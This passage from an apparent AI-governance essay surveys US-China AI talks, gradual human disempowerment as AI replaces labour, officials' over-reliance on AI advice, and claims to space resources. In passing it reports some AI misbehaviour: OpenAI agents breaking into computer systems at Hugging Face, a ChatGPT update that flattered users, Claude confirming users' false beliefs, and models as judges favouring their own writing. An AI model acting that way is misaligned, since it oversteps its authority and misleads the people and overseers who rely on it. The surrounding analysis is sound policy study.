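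That is enough time to fix vulnerable software or ask developers to delay a release, but far too little to negotiate a treaty, which can take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed up negotiations much. Diplomats who waited for a clear demonstration of danger would therefore probably begin after that capability had already spread.

The lag is not fixed. Developers could stop publishing their best models, and large models need expensive chips even when the weights are free. Test scores may also miss differences that matter in practice.

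Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A bilateral deal would therefore give them some time to recruit other countries, but not much.

A short lag also suggests that nobody has won yet, which helps the bargain over sharing. Automated research could quickly stretch a lead of a few months into one of several years. That lead would close the window for agreement, perhaps before either government noticed.

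### The US-China dialogue

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry scheduled the next round of talks for November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

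The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff and an agreed threshold for alerting each other. He suggested that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

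Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Press accounts describe the leaders' meeting, not a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round took place as planned. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

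None of this limits how capable AI may become, and the two governments differ on whether anyone should set such a limit. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, as its foreign ministry said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to as much as the relationship between the two countries allows, though he sees some value in the talks for building confidence.

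American chip policy could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent says China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy and is building its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. The restrictions may slow Chinese AI for now, but if China succeeds in building its own supply, inspectors could no longer count most of the world's AI chips by watching a few suppliers.

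The two leaders are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington and Beijing could each prepare for a working channel without the other's consent by requiring their own companies to report serious AI incidents. Each would then have information to share once the other was ready to receive it.

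## The end of the economy's need for human labour

The economy could lose its need for human labour so gradually that nobody could name the year it happened, yet the change might do more than any treaty to decide who holds power. Rulers share power and wealth with ordinary people partly because they need those people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems could meet those needs, people might lose the leverage behind many of their rights.

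### Why rulers share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why a rich elite would let poorer people vote. A war or a slump occasionally gives the poor a chance to threaten revolution. The elite could use force, but that is costly. It could promise higher wages, but the poor know that it could break the promise once the danger had passed. Offering the vote is more credible because it lets people keep choosing policy after the unrest ends. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect elites to accept democracy when unrest is dangerous but temporary and repression is expensive.

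Repression is expensive partly because the protesters are also workers. Suppose an elite earns 100 a year and a democracy would tax away 20. If crushing a revolt would cost 40 a year in strikes and damage, the elite does better to grant the vote. If machines did the work and the policing, repression might cost only 5, and the elite would do better to refuse.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI. They think states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offered programmers free meals and laundry to keep rivals from hiring them. AI that did the same work more cheaply would remove the financial reason to look after people. Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human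 teachers, but they doubt that a state with no use for educated workers would go on paying for schools.

### Disempowerment without a decisive moment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from rulers to society as a whole. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because all three need people to function. People exert some of their influence on these systems deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, but much of it is a by-product of taking part in them. For example, shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because they can do useful work.

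The economy might change first. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals that let AI decide. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make replacement more likely. People might still grow richer through investments or state payments, while AI-run businesses traded mostly with one another. In a worse case, those businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

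Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when they lost out to other groups. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to stories and arguments, so a harmful idea could spread among them even if it ruined every person who believed it.

States depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to join a coup, on citizens to pay taxes, and on judges to apply the law with some discretion. AI could replace all of them, making a government more capable and less dependent on its people. Officials who relied too heavily on AI advice could lose influence even if they kept their jobs.

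Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of human influence in one of these systems could spread to the rest, although people usually expect the systems to restrain one another. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it could prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

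None of these steps requires a breakthrough or a power-seeking AI system. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently without any decisive moment, and that the loss could end in extinction.

A gradual process can still have a point of no return, although some strategists reject the ranking of moments altogether because the change is gradual. A reasonable place to put that point is when a government could ignore both an election and a general strike and remain in power. Until then, voters could still tax AI companies or ban some uses of AI. The date might differ between countries, and it could pass unnoticed, because nobody learns whether an army will obey an unlawful order until someone gives one.

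According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, accounts like this also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled when it could do half of all work, people would keep the leverage they get from doing the other half. They might even gain leverage, because their tasks would be the bottleneck for everything else.

Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. This argument is more convincing for companies, which can go bankrupt, than for large, rich countries, which can survive years of slower growth.

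### Evidence from oil states

No known state has needed almost no workers, but some states need few taxpayers because they sell oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. This effect is substantial but too small to turn a full democracy into a dictatorship. Ross found some support for several explanations, including low taxes, which weaken demands for representation, and heavy spending on security forces.

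Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding that oil hinders democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also favour autocracy, they followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic, and if anything made them more so. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears in the same data after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep profits that foreign companies had collected.

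If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. Private companies might collect most of them, and a government that relied on taxing those companies would need the goodwill of a few firms more than that of its citizens.

Existing institutions matter too. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while states that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person.

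Autocracies with similar wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to spend on welfare. *The Intelligence Curse* treats this threat as weak protection against a government with AI, which could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones.

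Evidence from oil states suggests that oil revenue does more to stop democracy from starting than to destroy established democracies. Voting rights in rich democracies might therefore outlast the need for labour. Pensioners are an encouraging example, since most don't work or serve in the army, yet parties compete hard for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners' votes count because younger officials, judges and police respect the result, and because most workers expect to retire one day. In a country where almost nobody worked, neither condition would hold in the same way. Oil states also still need soldiers and engineers, so the end of the need for labour may threaten democracy more than their record suggests.

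The stakes are hard to separate from those of AI-enabled coups, because a leader who ignored an election would be carrying out a coup. This juncture adds the case in which nobody seizes power but elected governments slowly stop serving their voters. That outcome could be as lasting as a coup and, like a coup, would matter most in a country that became dominant.

### The first signs in employment

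The most closely watched data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6%.

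The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Reduced hiring draws little political attention because companies don't have to lay anyone off or fear a strike.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused them. Some differences between the groups began before generative AI, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also larger in ADP's data, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys.

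*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the fall in the junior share of new hires to remote work. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by exposure to remote work and to AI have a correlation of 0.77. The study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When each was modelled alone, a large difference in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share. With both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming undetectable.

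The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. He suggests that remote work and AI may be connected causes, because remote work broke office jobs into separate digital tasks that software could then take over.

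Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their gap persists when they account for remote work. Their study measures the number of young people employed rather than the junior share of hires, and it covers six more months. If remote work fully explained the gap, it should probably have narrowed as managers learned to train people remotely. It widened instead, which is some evidence that AI now plays a part.

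Evidence on recent graduates is no clearer. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts their unemployment rate at 5.7% in June, compared with 4.1% for all workers. But Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that graduates' position relative to other workers was already worsening before the pandemic. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019.

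Most American firms don't use AI. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used it in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the share that had, which rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Earlier figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

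The share of firms using AI understates how many workers it reaches, because large firms adopt it first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, that these firms employed 32% of workers, and that 57% of them applied AI to three or fewer business functions. An economy at this stage still needs nearly all of its workers, and any loss of bargaining power so far has fallen mainly on people looking for a first job.

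### What national accounts would show

Hiring data would probably change first, then labour's share of national income, then the mix of taxes. Labour's share measures workers' leverage better than wages do. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. If AI raises output to 150 and labour's share drops to 45%, workers receive 67.5. They are better off, and few would protest, although they now earn less than half of output. Rising pay would be poor evidence of safety because, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for years and then collapse before AI can do every task.

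A fall in labour's share of income would be ambiguous evidence that AI is replacing workers. The US share, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before generative AI, and economists still disagree about why. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

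Warning signs in tax data would come later. If companies took over the work but paid little tax at first, they would leave a gap in the budget, because governments collect income tax with each pay packet, while a firm investing heavily can deduct much of its spending. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a tax mix that resembles an oil state's. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. By the time a government drew a third of its revenue from AI companies, though, it would already have reason to put their interests first.

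The warning time for this juncture could be long, perhaps decades, but there is no agreement on which measurement should count as the warning. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers still have to identify the thresholds beyond which people lose meaningful influence. A sharp acceleration in AI research could also shorten the warning time from decades to a few years.

### What can wait and what can't

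Governments can postpone some of their response because they can act quickly once they know what is happening. In March 2020 the US Congress approved emergency payments to most households, and the first arrived within about three weeks. The right level of a basic income, the tax rate on AI profits and the content of retraining courses all depend on which jobs disappear and how fast. Nobody can foresee this, so detailed plans written now would probably need rewriting.

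Other measures depend on leverage that people may not have later. Suppose a strike would reduce employers' output by 10% today but by only 2% once AI can do the strikers' work. Employers would be better off accepting a lasting guarantee that lowers output by 5% than facing a strike today, but they would refuse the same guarantee later. In 2023 Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract ran only until May 2026, so writers have to defend the protection in each new round of negotiations with whatever leverage they still have.

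Measures that last longer include constitutional rights to vote and to strike, a legal minimum number of human officers in the police and army, and public ownership of shares in AI companies. They take years to win and are easiest to win while governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. Many economists already study employment, so an extra researcher would probably add more by working on these protections than by producing another estimate of job losses.

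Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* gives a different reason to start early. He thinks detailed policy for superintelligence should wait until human-level AI is in wide use, because people know too little now. But he wants work on jobs policy to begin at once, with political parties and unions involved, because the first workable proposals may head off reckless ones when mass layoffs make the subject explosive.

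Limits on AI are the least dependable of these measures. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight or restrict AI ownership of assets to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Ownership might last longer, depending on its terms. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended their constitution to make the state save part of its oil income in a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Citizens who wanted a secure income from AI would have to write the payment itself into the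 constitution, and would still need courts and officials willing to enforce it.

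## Reliance on AI judgement in government and strategy

Courts and officials can protect citizens only if they make their own decisions. If AI systems gave better advice on budgets, wars and laws than people could, judges and officials might gradually stop checking it. The juncture arrives when they can no longer check the advice or decide without it, so that AI systems in effect make the decisions that ministers still sign.

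Relying on AI with better judgement is justified when people can tell if its advice gets worse and can manage without it if it does. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its older physics-based one, because the AI model did better on many measures. Forecasters can compare each prediction with the weather a few days later, and they could return to the older model if the new one got worse. A finance minister who takes AI advice on a tax reform has neither safeguard. The effects take years to appear, nobody sees what the rejected option would have done, and the economists who used to do the analysis may have left.

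AI systems are also becoming good at judging world events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks people and language models for the probability of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026. A strategist who ignored such a good forecaster would plan worse. But a test can only score questions that soon have clear answers, and governments also want advice that nobody can score for decades, such as whether to sign a treaty.

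### Why sensible officials stop checking

Suppose an official gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI adviser gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of questions, and the adviser will be right in about 83% of those disagreements. Unless the official can tell when the adviser is wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. But an official who does that no longer catches any of the adviser's mistakes, including those on the 4% of questions that only the official had right. The department would then have little reason to keep paying for the official's review.

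People also follow automated advice even when they could tell that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against a picture guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials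 and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so relying too little on the AI was much more common than relying on it too much.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft and took the survey three years later. The difference persisted after a statistical adjustment for skill in the practice rounds.

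Participants in this experiment could check the advice, which was often wrong. Strategic advice from a very capable system would be harder to check and more often right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An excellent adviser might therefore get less scrutiny than a mediocre one.

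Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 cases they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. Time pressure didn't make the wrong changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

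Laboratory results may still overstate the danger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with nothing at stake, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Experts who can check the advice may be fairly safe. The worry about governments is that, after some years of good advice, fewer officials would have the expertise to check it.

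### Whose judgement would replace theirs

If officials stopped checking the advice they get from AI, their decisions would depend on the character and biases of the AI systems and on who owned them. Human advisers have biases too, but a minister usually has several advisers, and they eventually retire. One AI system could advise every ministry in a country, and ministries in other countries as well, so a single bias would push all their decisions in the same direction.

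A developer determines much of an AI system's character through training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days after users complained. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users noticed the flattery because it was crude. A slight bias towards higher military spending or the developer's own products would be much harder to spot.

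In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of four with two members at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really theirs, or actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development. In these cases, Claude seldom invented facts and more often confirmed what the user already believed.

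Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

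The study covered single conversations between private users and one company's product, not what those users did later. It therefore provides little evidence about how often officials defer to AI. It does give a reason to distrust one obvious safeguard, asking officials whether they are happy with the advice.

AI systems can also argue more persuasively than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and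 AI moved them by a further 4.6 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate ones were about as persuasive.

Five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. This decline is reassuring about a single conversation with a stranger, but an official who consults the same system every day might never be away from it long enough for the effect to fade.

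Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could choose which positions their models will argue for. Developers would then gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the models. Suppose a trade ministry, a union and an employers' group all use the same model to prepare for a negotiation. The model gives none of them an advantage over the others, but its supplier can affect what all three regard as a reasonable deal.

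### How governments use AI now

No government is known to have reached this juncture, but officials already use AI widely. According to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, 343,961 British officials answered the Civil Service People Survey for 2025, and 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The share was 50% at the Treasury and 48% at the Foreign Office. Argumenty i Fakty's *Telegraph* reports that the Telegraph ran 260 recent government documents through an AI-text detector, which flagged 7% as wholly or partly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and an official who uses AI to polish a document may still have done all the thinking.

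Some uses are closer to strategy. Britain used AI to help analyse the submissions to its 2025 Strategic Defence Review. The government refused to name the program, arguing that disclosure could harm future strategy (Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*). A program that summarises thousands of submissions helps determine which arguments the reviewers hear, even if the task sounds clerical.

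The US military's Maven system, which includes Claude, produced coordinates for missile strikes on Iran in 2026 and ranked the targets by importance, according to Futurism's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. Kahn and colleagues note that 20 people in an Army corps had earlier used Maven to match the work of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. If Maven failed during a war, those 20 people could not do that work themselves.

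The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also tested whether a government can stop using an AI adviser. In March 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude within six months. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff delaying the change and doing some data searches in Excel instead. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. But Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September the department was ready to meet that October date. A determined government can apparently leave one supplier in well under a year. The Pentagon was moving to other companies' AI models, though, so the episode doesn't show that it could do without AI advice.

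### Why the change is hard to notice

This is probably the hardest of the six junctures to see coming, because every step towards it looks sensible and a department can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should. A department might start using an AI assistant because its office software now includes one. Microsoft, for example, bundled its Copilot assistant into the British government's existing subscriptions for about 6% more, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. Staff then use the assistant to summarise papers, and later to recommend options. A manager notices that the recommendations are good and stops commissioning a second analysis. When the analyst who used to write it retires, the department doesn't hire a replacement.

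Outsiders can't easily observe this reliance. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request for ministers' conversations with chatbots (*Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025). Even an official may not know how much a colleague relied on AI for a briefing.

The people who would normally raise the alarm may be relying on the same AI advice as the government. Suppose a ministry, its auditor and a newspaper each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a policy. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they all rely on one model that has a 10% chance of missing it, they will all miss it one time in ten. The model could also miss the ministry's overreliance on AI if the auditor asks it to check for that.

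The most obvious measure is how often officials overrule the advice, but a falling rate is ambiguous. It could mean that the advice has improved or that officials have stopped reading it. Other measures would help to separate the two:

- Inspectors could plant known errors in a small share of recommendations and count how many officials catch. If officials caught 60 of 100 one year and 20 the next, they would be checking less carefully, whatever the overruling rate.
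- Departments could hold drills in which staff make a real decision without AI, then record how long it took and how good it was.
- A separate team could list the options before seeing the AI system's list. This would reveal options that the system leaves out, which officials never get the chance to overrule.
- Auditors could check whether staff must explain in writing why they rejected advice but not why they accepted it, since that rule makes acceptance the easy choice.

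The point of no return probably comes when the last people who could do the work unaided leave. Training a senior analyst can take a decade, so a government that started training replacements only after a failed drill would have to rely on the AI system for years.

### What present work can change

AI developers already publish rules for how their models should behave, including when they give advice. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be even-handed on contested political questions and encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from steering users towards an agenda. Because these rules are public, outsiders can test whether a model follows them, for example by asking it to assess the same policy attributed first to one party and then to a rival.

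Rules need such tests because training may not enforce them. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite unhealthy deference, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged answers that took over the user's judgement.

Governments can also run their own checks. Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026) reports that Estonia's justice and digital ministry rated popular AI applications and warned against any use of three of them. The ministry gave the state's own chatbot network only a yellow rating, which shows that a government can be frank about its own systems. A critic in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* wants Britain to keep public records of the mistakes made by Humphrey, its set of AI tools for officials,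 which would give auditors something to measure.

Buying AI advice from rival suppliers would make a single company's bias easier to see, because officials could investigate cases where the systems disagree. It would work less well if the systems had been trained on similar data and made the same mistakes.

Changes to how officials work may be cheaper. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that asking people to decide before they see the AI system's answer reduces over-reliance. Adding explanations can make people trust the system too much, unless checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. British draft guidance reminds staff that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI (Tom's Hardware's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*), but they can't meaningfully exercise that responsibility if they can't judge the AI's advice.

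Early choices matter because later systems may inherit them, and some strategists would prioritise work on this early stage for that reason. Forethought's essay on the first type of transformative AI describes a path on which AI becomes part of the infrastructure people use to find information and make decisions, and developers then fit more capable systems into it. Maven already contains prompts and workflows that its builders made with Anthropic's coding tool, so anyone replacing Claude must rebuild them. Governments may also ask their current AI system to help choose its successor. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models acting as judges tend to prefer their own writing, and this bias could favour a successor from the same company.

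A particular bias in a model might not last, since developers replace models every few months and can correct faults in the next version. The loss of people who can work without AI would last longer, because a new model wouldn't bring them back.

Relying too little on AI judgement also has costs. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human decisions to become a bottleneck as technology accelerates, and they want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI unnecessarily hard to use. As an example of slow decisions, they cite a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, which US regulators held almost a month after the company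 announced its trial results, possibly because of a rule on public notice. Some governments are already slow to adopt AI. Seven months after Britain signed an agreement with OpenAI, the responsible department had not tried any projects under it, according to IT Brief UK.

A government can keep its ability to check AI advice by checking only a sample of decisions. In, say, one decision out of twenty, chosen at random and including some of the most important, it could require officials to write down their own view before seeing the AI system's. They could follow the advice freely in the rest. This would keep their skills in use, and comparing the two views would show in which subjects the system was the better judge.

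## Claims to space resources and the legal status of digital minds

Governments that can still check AI advice might reasonably postpone some hard questions until they have better advisers. These could include who may own a star system and whether an AI system can own anything or be owned. Neither question needs a final answer soon, but lawmakers and companies are already adopting small rules on both. Nearly all work on distant junctures can wait unless these early rules influence the final ones, in which case some of it is needed now.

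### Why the first claims to stars might last

In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever held one at the start could keep it indefinitely. Owners might later sell some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Unlike most kinds of lock-in, this one would happen by default, without anyone seeking it. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold essentially all resources from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Officials could design a fairer procedure, but a misguided one would have equally lasting results.

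MacAskill thinks space settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

A rough calculation supports him on energy. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10^19 joules, so sending a tonne to each of 200 billion stars would take about two hours of the Sun's output. If the craft carried the fuel needed to slow down on arrival and expelled it at a tenth of the speed of light, each would weigh over 200 times more at launch, and the total would rise to about three weeks of output.

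But people capture almost none of the Sun's output, and those two hours of it equal more than four billion years of the world's present energy use. Anyone settling the whole galaxy would first have to build enormous collectors around the Sun. A few early claims would need much less energy. Launching a ten-kilogram craft with its fuel would take about 6% of what the world uses in a year.

Building the cargo would be harder than supplying the energy. MacAskill's craft would carry an AGI and nanoscale robots that could build an industrial base from local material, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Nobody has built a self-reproducing factory on Earth, let alone one that weighs a few kilograms.

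The strategic assumption is also uncertain. An attacker has to cross light years of empty space, while the defender has a whole star's energy and materials. But the defender might get little notice. If an attacker ten light years away launched a one-tonne projectile at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch, with the energy of about 130,000 megatons of TNT. Such a weapon could destroy a settlement but not capture it. The threat of destruction could still make the settlement obey a distant rival. The first allocation might then remain formally in place, but the settlement would have lost its independence.

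Launching first might not decide the first allocation either. A craft travelling at half the speed of light would take 20 years to reach a star ten light years away. If a rival launched eight years later at 90% of the speed of light, its craft would arrive about a year earlier. Early claims would be secure only once craft travelled close to the maximum speed.

How space resources are divided also depends on what happens on Earth first. A state or company that already dominated all others could divide them as it liked. Part of the stakes of space therefore belongs to earlier junctures, above all the one that determines who controls the most capable AI systems.

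### What the law allows

More than 110 states, including every major space power, belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It leaves all states free to explore and use space, and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. It forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, and that wording also covers stars.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention material mined in space. In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they obtain there, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing, since nobody owns the high seas but a crew owns its catch. More than 50 states, but not China or Russia, have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which adopt the same position on extraction.

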